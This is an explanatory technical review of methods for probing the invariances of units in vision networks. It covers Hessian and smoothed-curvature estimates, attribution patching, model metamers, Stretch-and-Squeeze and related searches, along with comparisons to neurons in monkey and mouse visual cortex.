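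A preferred input can also lie exactly on a kink, where the Hessian does not exist. Estimating the Hessian from the gradients at two nearby points will still give a number. For the unit x1 − |x2| at its preferred input (1, 0), the estimated second derivative in the x2 direction is −1/ε, where ε is the distance from the input to each point. This estimate depends entirely on the choice of ε, and is −10 for ε = 0.1 and −100 for ε = 0.01.

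The published demonstrations of the Hessian method avoided both difficulties because their units squared their inputs. Zeiler and Fergus's network used ReLU and max pooling, which are piecewise linear, but it also normalised contrast by dividing each response by a measure of activity in other feature maps. This division has curvature, so the Hessian of a higher unit would not have been exactly zero. It would have reflected the contrast normalisation and missed the effect of units switching on and off. In a plain ReLU network, the local approximation is linear, which is even simpler than the quadratic that Zeiler and Fergus considered too simple for higher layers.

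Smooth activation functions, which are standard in vision transformers, give non-zero second derivatives, but these can be unstable. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) analyses very wide, untrained networks that take a single number as input and have random weights scaled to keep first derivatives stable from layer to layer. In these networks, the second derivative either is zero almost everywhere, as with ReLU, or has a variance that grows without limit as layers are added.

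### Smoothing, and the choice of scale

A common remedy is to replace each ReLU with *softplus*, a smooth function with a parameter β:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

Replacing ReLU with softplus spreads each kink over a short distance, so the kink affects the second derivative at nearby inputs. When β is large, softplus stays close to ReLU, and its second derivative is concentrated around x = 0 in a peak of height β/4 and width roughly 1/β.

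Another approach leaves the network alone and adds random noise to the image. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients at many noisy copies, which gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network's output. Averaging Hessians in the same way achieves nothing for a ReLU network, since the average of zeros is zero. *SmoothHess* instead multiplies each noise pattern δ by the gradient it produces:

Hessian of the blurred output = average of δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ / σ²

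where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value. For f = −|x| at x = 0, the gradient is −1 when δ is positive and +1 when it is negative, so each product is −|δ|. The average is about −0.8σ, and dividing by σ² gives −0.8/σ. The formula detects the kink from the way the gradient changes with the noise, even though every individual second derivative is zero.

The amount of smoothing can change which direction a unit appears more sensitive to. Suppose a unit's response is 10 − ReLU(a − 0.1) − 3 ReLU(b − 1), starting at a = b = 0. The response begins to fall when a exceeds 0.1 or b exceeds 1, but it falls three times as steeply with b. The unit therefore appears more sensitive to a under light smoothing and more sensitive to b under heavy smoothing.

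| Smoothing | Second derivative towards a | Second derivative towards b | Flatter direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | −2.42 | about 0 | b |
| Noise, σ = 1 | −0.40 | −0.73 | a |
| Softplus, β = 10 | −1.97 | −0.001 | b |
| Softplus, β = 1 | −0.25 | −0.59 | a |

Both rankings are correct, because the unit is more invariant to b for small changes and to a for large ones. A step of length 1 towards a lowers the response by 0.9, while the same step towards b leaves it unchanged. A step of length 2 lowers it by 1.9 towards a and by 3 towards b. The smoothing scale therefore has to match the size of the change being studied.

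Noise that is small in each pixel also moves an image a long way in input space. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 noisy copies with a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the input range, partly following the recommendations for SmoothGrad. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise of 10% in each of the 150,528 values moves the image a distance of about 39, where 1 is the full range of a single value. Almost all the noisy copies lie close to that distance from the original, so the smoothed gradient describes the network's response there more than its response near the image.

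Softplus offers less control than averaging over noise because it smooths each hidden unit separately. *SmoothHess* tests both methods on a network trained to reproduce K·x1·x2, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the signs of x1 and x2. At the origin, averaging over noise gave an interaction of about 2.5, the mean of the four values, for all but the smallest amounts of noise. The softplus estimate matched 2.5 only for a narrow range of β. Even a stable average can fail to describe the network's behavior in any region, since none of the four quadrants has an interaction of 2.5.

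Replacing the activation function may also change the network too much. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced ReLU with a smoother function in a ResNet-50 already trained on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level, whereas a network trained with the smoother function from the start reached 75%. They recommend keeping ReLU and differentiating the logarithm of the class probability, which has non-zero second derivatives because of the softmax. But within any linear piece, all of that curvature comes from the softmax, as it does for the loss, so this approach does not help with hidden units, whose activations are computed before the softmax.

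### How well does a smoothed quadratic fit?

*SmoothHess* comes close to testing Zeiler and Fergus's claim on a deep unit. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers chose the unit that responded most strongly to cat images. They predicted its response at random points around test images and measured the mean squared error of these predictions.

| Prediction from | Within a distance of 0.25 | Within a distance of 1 |
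|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.000013 | 0.00083 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.0000008 | 0.00016 |

Adding the quadratic term to SmoothGrad reduced the error by a factor of 16 at the shorter distance and 5 at the longer one, so a quadratic can describe a high-level unit quite well, at least close to the input. These distances are small, though. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is about 0.018 per value.

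The same paper used the approximations to search for changes that lower the predicted class's probability. Adding the quadratic term to SmoothGrad made these attacks more effective in 12 of 15 comparisons and made no difference in two. In the last, the largest attack on CIFAR-10, 4.5% of predictions survived with the term and none without it. The researchers suggest that the network's behaviour over such a large area may be too complex for the extra term to help. This is roughly Zeiler and Fergus's objection, except that the problem appears at a certain distance from the image rather than at a certain layer.

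### Peaks without a flattest direction

When Wang and Ponce compared the nearest and farthest images around a unit's peak, they covered larger distances. They chose their adversarially trained ResNet-50 because it ranked highly in a benchmark that compares networks with the visual cortex, and they sampled 60 units in each of six layers. For a unit with the peak image I*, they searched for generated images I that minimised

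|f(I) − c| + μ D(I, I*)

Here c is the target response and D is a perceptual distance between images. A positive μ leads to the nearest image with that response and a negative μ to the farthest. Some searches started at the peak and others at random images. With 11 response levels, five kinds of search and 40 repetitions, this came to 792,000 runs.

Units in the middle layers had flat directions, which a Hessian could in principle find, but in the second-to-last layer the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest was only 1.77 ± 0.46. Wang and Ponce compare a unit with such an even peak to a *radial basis function*, whose response depends only on the distance r from a central point. One example is exp(−r²/2). Close to the peak, the quadratic 1 − r²/2 fits it very well, but all of its curvatures there are equal. Any set of perpendicular directions could therefore serve as the eigenvectors,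 and the Hessian method would produce a series of videos in an arbitrary order.

This result qualifies the original objection. Near the peak, the highest units Wang and Ponce measured were simpler than those in the middle, and a quadratic approximation would have been accurate but uninformative. They also suggest why many invariances are hard to describe. If a unit responds to several features, more of one can make up for less of another, and most such exchanges do not correspond to a named transformation such as rotation.

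Wang and Ponce conclude that high-level units have several separate peaks in their response, while ridges of strong response partly connect the peaks of mid-level units. Searches that started from random images found images with the same response that were farther from the peak than any found by starting at the peak. The distance was 1.53 and 1.62 times as large in two blocks in the middle of the network, and the ratio was larger still in higher layers. A Hessian describes the response only near the peak where it is computed, so finding the other peaks requires a search beyond that neighbourhood. Wang and Ponce's conclusion assumes that a search from one peak can explore everything connected to it. If the search sometimes gets stuck, some peaks that look separate may be joined.

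Wang and Ponce mapped how 90 sites in the visual cortex of monkeys responded to a two-dimensional family of images. They then checked how far below the peak a contour of the response remained a single closed loop. Contours stayed single loops to lower levels in the inferior temporal cortex than in the primary visual cortex, which suggests sharper, more isolated peaks. The network's units changed in the same way from early to late layers.

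However, the even fall in response depends on the distance metric. LPIPS, the perceptual metric used here, compares images by their features in a trained network. If the metric and the unit rely on similar features, the response will fall evenly with distance. Changes that don't affect the metric add no distance, so they can't appear as a long, flat direction. In pixel space, the same unit would probably have many flat directions, most of them meaningless to a person.

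### Curvature of one part and of the whole network

A deep unit's curvature can't be inferred from the curvature of the individual functions inside the network alone, because later layers transform their outputs. Suppose one component squares its input z, which gives a second derivative of 2, and the next layer multiplies the result by 0.1. The second derivative of the output is then only 0.2. Suppose another component passes z on unchanged, and the next layer multiplies it by 3 and squares it. The output is then 9z², which has a second derivative of 18, even though the component itself has no curvature.

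Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found such a mismatch in language models. They studied *activation patching*, which replaces an internal component's value with its value for a slightly different text and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching saves computation by predicting this change from a gradient. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of each neuron's activation function (the local curvature) with the curvature of the final output with respect to that neuron. Across three families of models, the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Using the local curvature to correct the gradient's prediction produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

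Using the curvature of the whole network worked better. It reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task, in one case from 7.4% to 0.6%. The exception was a task for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where the error rose from 22% to 47% because the change was too large for a single quadratic to approximate. Recomputing the gradient and curvature at five points along the change reduced the error to 18%.

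A second-order correction can overshoot, as it does for the function 1 − exp(−z). Between z = 0 and z = 3, the function rises by 0.95. The gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 3. Adding the quadratic term changes this to 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which is farther from the true value and has the wrong sign. Taking five smaller steps, each with its own gradient and second derivative, gives 0.88.

These experiments concern internal activations of language models, so the numbers do not apply directly to pixels. The argument still applies, because a deep unit's response to an image also passes through many layers. Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the quadratic term by that of the first-order prediction; a large ratio suggests the gradient is unreliable. The ratio is undefined when the gradient predicts no effect, but those changes are the most interesting for studying invariance. For them, one has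 to look at the size of the quadratic term itself.

### How training changes input curvature

The range over which a gradient is useful depends on more than depth. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) measures it by dividing the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. Half this ratio times the length of a step bounds the error of a linear prediction, as a fraction of the largest change the gradient could predict for a step of that length. For x1² + x2² at (3, 4), the Hessian has size 2 and the gradient has length 10, so the ratio is 0.2. The bound is 1% for a step of 0.1 and 50% for a step of 5. In a ReLU network, the ratio is zero between kinks, so the bound holds only until the step reaches the first kink.

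Training can change this range considerably. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how much a small change to an image can alter the gradient map while leaving the network's log-probabilities about the same. Their score ranges from near 0, when the gradient's direction barely changes, to about 2, when it reverses completely. They trained every network from scratch on the ten-class version of ImageNet.

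| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Vision transformer accuracy | Vision transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |

A larger learning rate made the ResNet-50's maps about as stable as the penalty did, in roughly a quarter of the time. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this through the curvature of the training loss over the weights. Training with large steps cannot settle in a narrow valley of that loss, so it ends in a flatter one, and under certain assumptions flatness over the weights implies lower curvature over the input. One of these assumptions, that the loss has second derivatives everywhere, is false for a ReLU network. The measured improvement does not depend on the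 proof, but it concerns class outputs and does not show whether the peaks of hidden units also became flatter.

In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) measures how quickly derivatives grow from one order to the next. This growth matters because a quadratic approximation leaves out every order above the second. In small networks trained on a toy dataset and on handwritten digits, the rate changed predictably during training. Penalizing it made the networks smoother, with accuracy similar to that of another method for finding flat solutions.

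These differences limit how far Wang and Ponce's ResNet-50 results apply to other networks. Adversarial training made gradients less sensitive in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiment, and it is also known to make gradient maps sparser and closer to what people perceive as the object. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) accounts for the sparsity with a proof for two-layer ReLU networks, using a gradient penalty that resembles adversarial training. High-level units in a network that wasn't adversarially trained could have more jagged peaks with less equal slopes. Repeating the 792,000 searches on such a network would test this.

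## Searching for different inputs that give the same response

Images that look nothing alike can belong to the same level set. Derivatives at one image describe the level set only near that image, and tests of shifts or rotations find only the invariances that researchers thought to test. Several research groups have instead searched for images that differ greatly but produce a high response from a unit, or the same activity in a whole layer.

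### Moving away from the preferred input

Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, treated the network as a black box. Their search measured a unit's response to any image it tried but never computed a derivative. It first found the unit's preferred input x⁺ among images of a fixed norm. Then, for each of five angles δ from 18 to 90 degrees, it looked for the image x with the highest response under the condition (for a norm of 1)

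x · x⁺ = cos δ

The five images form an *invariance path*. Looking for the lowest response at each angle gives a *selectivity path*. The search at each angle starts from the image found at the previous angle. It creates random variations of the image, measures the responses and moves the next batch towards the best variations. Each step along the path used up to 20 measurements per input value, so the number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of input values, N, while a Hessian has N² entries.

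This search can find invariances that second derivatives miss. For the unit |x1| + |x2|, no derivative at the preferred input distinguishes a change of phase from a move towards the ignored input x3. But a search 54 degrees from the preferred input can distinguish them, because the response there is 81% of its maximum for the change of phase and 59% for the move towards x3.

Searching step by step can also lead to the wrong route. In the earlier Hessian example, the response along the first route is 0.9 + 0.1 cos 4t, which dips and recovers, and the response along the second is cos t. At 18 degrees the response is higher along the second route (95% against 93%), but by 36 degrees it is slightly higher along the first. A search that chose the second route at 18 degrees may not reach the first.

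A linear unit's response falls as cos δ in every direction, which gives a baseline for a unit without special invariances. *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2016) measured how far each path departed from this baseline in 3,200 units from networks with one convolutional layer and 3,200 from networks with two. Moving along the invariance paths of the one-layer units mostly changed the phase of a striped pattern. The two-layer units tolerated more complicated changes of shape. The amount of invariance hardly differed between the two groups, but the two-layer units were much more selective. Their responses fell much faster than the baseline along their selectivity paths, while the one-layer units' responses never fell faster than the baseline.

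All these networks had random filters, so the results reflect architecture rather than learning. A few paths also reached higher responses than the supposed preferred input produced, which means the first search had missed the maximum.

### Sets of images that differ from one another

A path follows one route, but a unit may tolerate several unrelated changes. Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of images together, using gradient ascent from random noise to maximise the sum of three terms:

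- the unit's responses to all the images
- α times the log-probability of the images under a model of natural images
- λ times the smallest distance between any two images in the batch

The third term uses the smallest distance because an average can be misleading. If half the images had one phase and half had the opposite phase, the batch would contain only two different images, but the average distance would still be large, while the smallest would be zero.

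Raising λ makes the images more varied but eventually weakens the response. Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average response above 80% of the maximum for a model complex cell and above 90% for trained networks. On the complex cell, the distance term gave six images with evenly spaced phases, which covered the whole invariance.

In VGG-19, the method found two main kinds of unit. *Texture detectors* respond to a pattern wherever it appears. One responded most strongly to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position or orientation of the lines. *Shape detectors* respond to a pattern only in a particular place, but still respond when it is slightly deformed. One responded to circular patterns of various sizes and colours in the lower half of its receptive field.

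To measure phase invariance, the researchers generated a texture twice as large as the unit's receptive field and optimised it so that every window cut from it would excite the unit. They then divided the average response to these windows by the average response to the batch of varied images. Texture detectors responded about equally to both, while shape detectors responded much less to the windows.

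They also averaged the varied images in pairs. This destroyed the patterns that texture detectors need, but shape detectors still responded strongly. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

The early layers of ResNet-50 had almost no units with this phase invariance, although many units there tolerated local deformations. Ordinary preferred inputs would not have revealed this difference between the networks. Both had learned to classify ImageNet photographs with comparable accuracy, so the task alone does not determine which invariances a network learns.

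### Invariances of neurons in visual cortex

Researchers can apply the same approach to the brain if they first train a network to predict how neurons respond to images. Cadena and colleagues did this for the primary visual cortex of monkeys and found the familiar simple and complex cells but no other major invariances.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found a new kind of invariance in mice. They recorded neurons while awake mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained networks overnight to predict the responses. For each neuron, they generated 20 images whose pixels differed as much as possible, while keeping the predicted response to each image at or above 85% of the response to the preferred input. The next day, they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight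 mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the preferred input.

As a control, the researchers changed the preferred input in random directions. These control images were closer to the preferred input than any of the varied images, but produced only 55% as much response as the varied images. Small random changes barely affect most units, but these larger ones weakened the response, so the search had found directions that the neurons specifically tolerated.

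Many of the neurons had what Ding and colleagues call *bipartite invariance*. One part of the receptive field must contain a fixed pattern, while the other can contain any piece of a certain texture. To test this description, they built images with a fixed part and a texture part, which produced 86% of the response to the varied images. Filling the whole receptive field with texture produced only 31%.

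They also searched more than 41 million crops of natural images. Only 0.006% of them reached 85% of the preferred input's response in the model, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops. The crops resembled the generated images but were less varied. Collecting the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, like the nine that Zeiler and Fergus used for each feature map, can therefore miss much of the variation to which the unit is invariant.

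Any finite set of images leaves gaps. In *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues instead trained a network to produce a continuous family of images. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025), the network takes a pixel's position and a number z that runs around a loop, and returns that pixel's brightness. As z changes, the image changes gradually. For a complex cell, for instance, the stripes in the image move through every phase.

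Bashiri and colleagues then shifted, rotated and rescaled one neuron's whole family of images to test how strongly the images could excite another neuron. The result depends on which neuron's images are used, because a simple cell's single pattern can fully excite a complex cell, but most of a complex cell's patterns will not excite a simple cell. In a model of neurons in macaque visual cortex, the method found groups that included simple and complex cells. However, a single loop of images cannot represent every combination of two independent invariances, such as phase and size.

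### Model metamers

Two colours are metamers if they are physically different but look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the idea to whole layers of a network. They recorded a layer's activity for a photograph, then started from random noise and used gradient descent on the pixels until the layer's activity was nearly the same. For example, in a layer with only the units x1² + x2² and x3, the inputs (3, 4, 7) and (−4, 3, 7) are metamers because both give (25, 7).

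Each layer in these networks receives only the output of the one before, so two images that match exactly at one layer also match at all later ones. The set of metamers can therefore grow with depth but never shrink. In practice the matches are approximate. Feather and colleagues accepted an image only if the network put it in the same class as the photograph and the activity it produced matched the photograph's far more closely than the activities for two random training examples matched each other.

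If a network's invariances are also invariances of human vision, people should recognise the metamers. Groups of about 20 people sorted them into 16 categories. For all ten standard visual networks in the main experiments, people recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell to near chance for metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results. In networks trained to recognise speech, metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

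This is consistent with the mismatch that Berardino and colleagues found for small distortions in the deeper layers of VGG16. Metamers show that the mismatch extends to images that look nothing like the original. They also complicate the usual account, in which deeper layers become invariant to irrelevant changes such as pose, because these layers are also invariant to changes that make the object unrecognizable to people.

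Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers from many visual networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Much of the invariance in late layers therefore seems to be specific to the individual trained network rather than required for object recognition.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Reducing aliasing also helped, mainly in the middle layers. An AlexNet with less aliasing had much more recognisable metamers than another modified AlexNet that was equally robust. No change made late-layer metamers as recognisable as natural images.

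A network could pass the test without seeing as people do. One that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be the original images. The search also samples metamers unevenly, so the results do not show what proportion of all metamers look like noise.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to networks that process graphs instead of images. Feather and colleagues could not generate metamers for human vision because nobody has access to all of its internal responses, but *MAME* uses people's perceptual judgements to guide a search for metamers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that each of four models agreed with people at close to chance level on images optimised to expose its own errors. The models agreed with people more often on images that targeted a different model,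 which also suggests that part of the mismatch is specific to each network.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Metamers preserve the activity of an entire layer. The *Stretch-and-Squeeze* method of Tausani and colleagues preserves the response of just one unit and explicitly pushes everything else away from a reference image x_ref. It has two objectives:

- Stretch: make ‖a(x) − a(x_ref)‖ as large as possible
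- Squeeze: make |f(x) − f(x_ref)| as small as possible

Here f is the unit's response, and a is the list of pixel values or the activity of a chosen earlier layer. The search adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers, which a pretrained image generator turns into a picture. It needs no gradients and uses the same kind of evolutionary algorithm that Tsai and Cox used.

The method ranks images on two separate objectives, a larger distance from the reference and a smaller loss of response, rather than on one combined score. Suppose image A lies at a distance of 200 from the reference and loses 20% of the response, B lies at 250 and loses 30%, and C lies at 190 and loses 35%. C ranks below A because it is worse on both objectives. Neither A nor B is better than the other on both, and the search then favours A because it loses less of the response.

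Tausani and colleagues first applied the method to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50. They used each unit's preferred input as the reference and ran ten searches per unit. When they stretched the pixels, the resulting images were on average 271 away from the reference; a completely black image and a completely white one are 388 apart. The response fell by 34% on average. The images differed more from the reference than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies of it did, and they preserved the response better than the most extreme of those copies.

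Reversing the objectives produced images at a distance of only 72 that eliminated the response. The size of a change in pixel space is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a unit.

A 34% loss is large compared with the 10% to 20% that other searches allow. Tausani and colleagues call it minor because most of the images still excited the unit more strongly than 99.9% of natural images did. But 63% of the searches that stretched the pixels ran out of time before meeting the stopping rule. The rule required at least 90% of the current images to match the unit's strongest response to any ImageNet training photograph, and in the searches that ran out of time, the response averaged 85% of that level.

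The kind of invariance depended on which representation the researchers stretched. They also tested whether people could recognise the resulting images, this time starting from natural photographs in 12 categories. Twenty-five people each viewed 540 images, each for 50 milliseconds, and chose a category for each one. The table compares recognition within each network. Overall, people recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's.

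| Stretched representation | Main changes in the image | Recognition, robust network | Recognition, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightness and contrast | Highest | Low |
| Middle layer | Texture and colour | Intermediate | Low |
| Late layer | Pose, viewpoint, number of objects | Lowest | Highest |

People recognised the robust network's preferred inputs about as well as natural photographs. The stretched images show that this agreement between people and the network weakens for changes in the late layers, so testing only preferred inputs could overstate how closely adversarial training had matched the network to human perception.

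Not all robust networks show this pattern. The ResNet50 above was trained against changes of limited total size. In a network trained against changes of limited size in each pixel, stretching later layers produced images that other robust networks recognised equally well or better. For a vision transformer, stretching the pixels gave the least recognisable images, while stretching the middle and late layers gave results similar to each other.

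The trend for standard networks need not contradict the metamer results, in which images from late layers were the least recognisable, because depth means something different in each method. Making a late-layer metamer keeps that layer's activity the same and lets the pixels vary freely, whereas stretching a late layer pushes its activity away from the reference while keeping one output the same.

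For one output unit, Tausani and colleagues collected 500 images per stretched representation. Describing 95% of their variation took between 230 and 340 perpendicular directions in pixel space, but a method that allows for curved sets estimated only 10 to 30 dimensions. This suggests that the images lie on a strongly curved surface. If so, a Hessian's eigenvectors at one image would describe the surface poorly farther from that image. The evidence is limited to this unit and to images that the generator could produce.

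### How the choice of search affects the result

The main searches differ in what they hold constant and how they measure difference:

| Search | What stays the same | What makes images different | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Cox | One unit's response, as far as possible | A set angle from the preferred input | No |
| Cadena and colleagues | At least 90% of one unit's maximum, on average | Distance in the layer below | Yes |
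| Ding and colleagues | At least 85% of one model neuron's maximum | Distance in pixels | Yes |
| Feather and colleagues | Activity of a whole layer | Nothing explicit, but the search starts from noise | Yes |
| Tausani and colleagues | One unit's response, as far as possible | Distance in pixels or in a chosen layer | No |

An image generator restricts the search to natural-looking pictures, which makes the results easier to interpret but hides other invariances. In Stretch-and-Squeeze, the standard network's images lacked the fine, repetitive patterns that usually appear in such a network's preferred inputs. Tausani and colleagues attribute their absence to the generator. They chose a fairly simple one because more powerful generators might add realistic details that the unit does not respond to.

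Feather and colleagues avoided such constraints because they wanted to see network invariances that people do not share. When they added a preference for smooth images, people recognised a standard network's metamers more often, though still less often than those of an adversarially trained network.

*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) demonstrates the opposite effect by adding a term to the search that makes any network appear to share very few invariances with people. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, and the paper recommends comparing networks without such extra terms. The same level set can contain both recognisable and unrecognisable images, and a constraint influences which the search finds.

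The distance measure has a similar influence. Cadena and colleagues compared images by their activity in the layer just below the unit. As with Wang and Ponce's perceptual metric, changes that don't affect this layer's activity add no distance, so the search does not favor them. Pixel distance avoids this problem but gives a lot of weight to brightness and contrast. The choice mattered little for the mouse neurons, at least, since Ding and colleagues obtained similar images when they replaced pixel distance with a distance based on the activity of many neurons.

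The response threshold affects how varied the images can be, even for a unit with no special invariance. Among images of a fixed norm, a linear unit keeps at least 90% of its maximum response up to 26 degrees from its preferred input, and at least 66% up to 49 degrees. Two images on opposite sides of the preferred input can therefore be 52 degrees apart with a 90% threshold and 97 degrees apart with a 66% threshold. Varied images are evidence of learned invariance only if they are more varied than those found for a suitable baseline, such as a linear unit or a network with random weights.

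Three of the five searches use gradients, but only to decide how to change the image next. The evidence of invariance is the response to the final image, which anyone can check by running the network. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) uses gradients this way to move an image towards a very different one while the network stays confident in the original class. At each step, the algorithm takes the difference Δ between the target and the current image and removes the part that lies along the gradient g:

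Δ − (Δ · g / ‖g‖²) g

It moves a short distance in the remaining direction, makes a small correction to keep the confidence high, and computes a new gradient.

The same procedure, with the correction holding the response constant, distinguishes x1² + x2² from 6x1 + 8x2, which have the same gradient at (3, 4). If the target is (−4, 3), Δ is (−7, −1), and removing the part along the gradient (6, 8) leaves (−4, 3) for both units. A tenth of that step leads to (2.6, 4.3), where the first unit's gradient is (5.2, 8.6) and the second's is still (6, 8). If the steps are small enough, the first unit's path follows the circle to (−4, 3), where its response is still 25. The second unit's path follows a straight line and stops at (−1, 7), the closest point to the target where its response is still 50.
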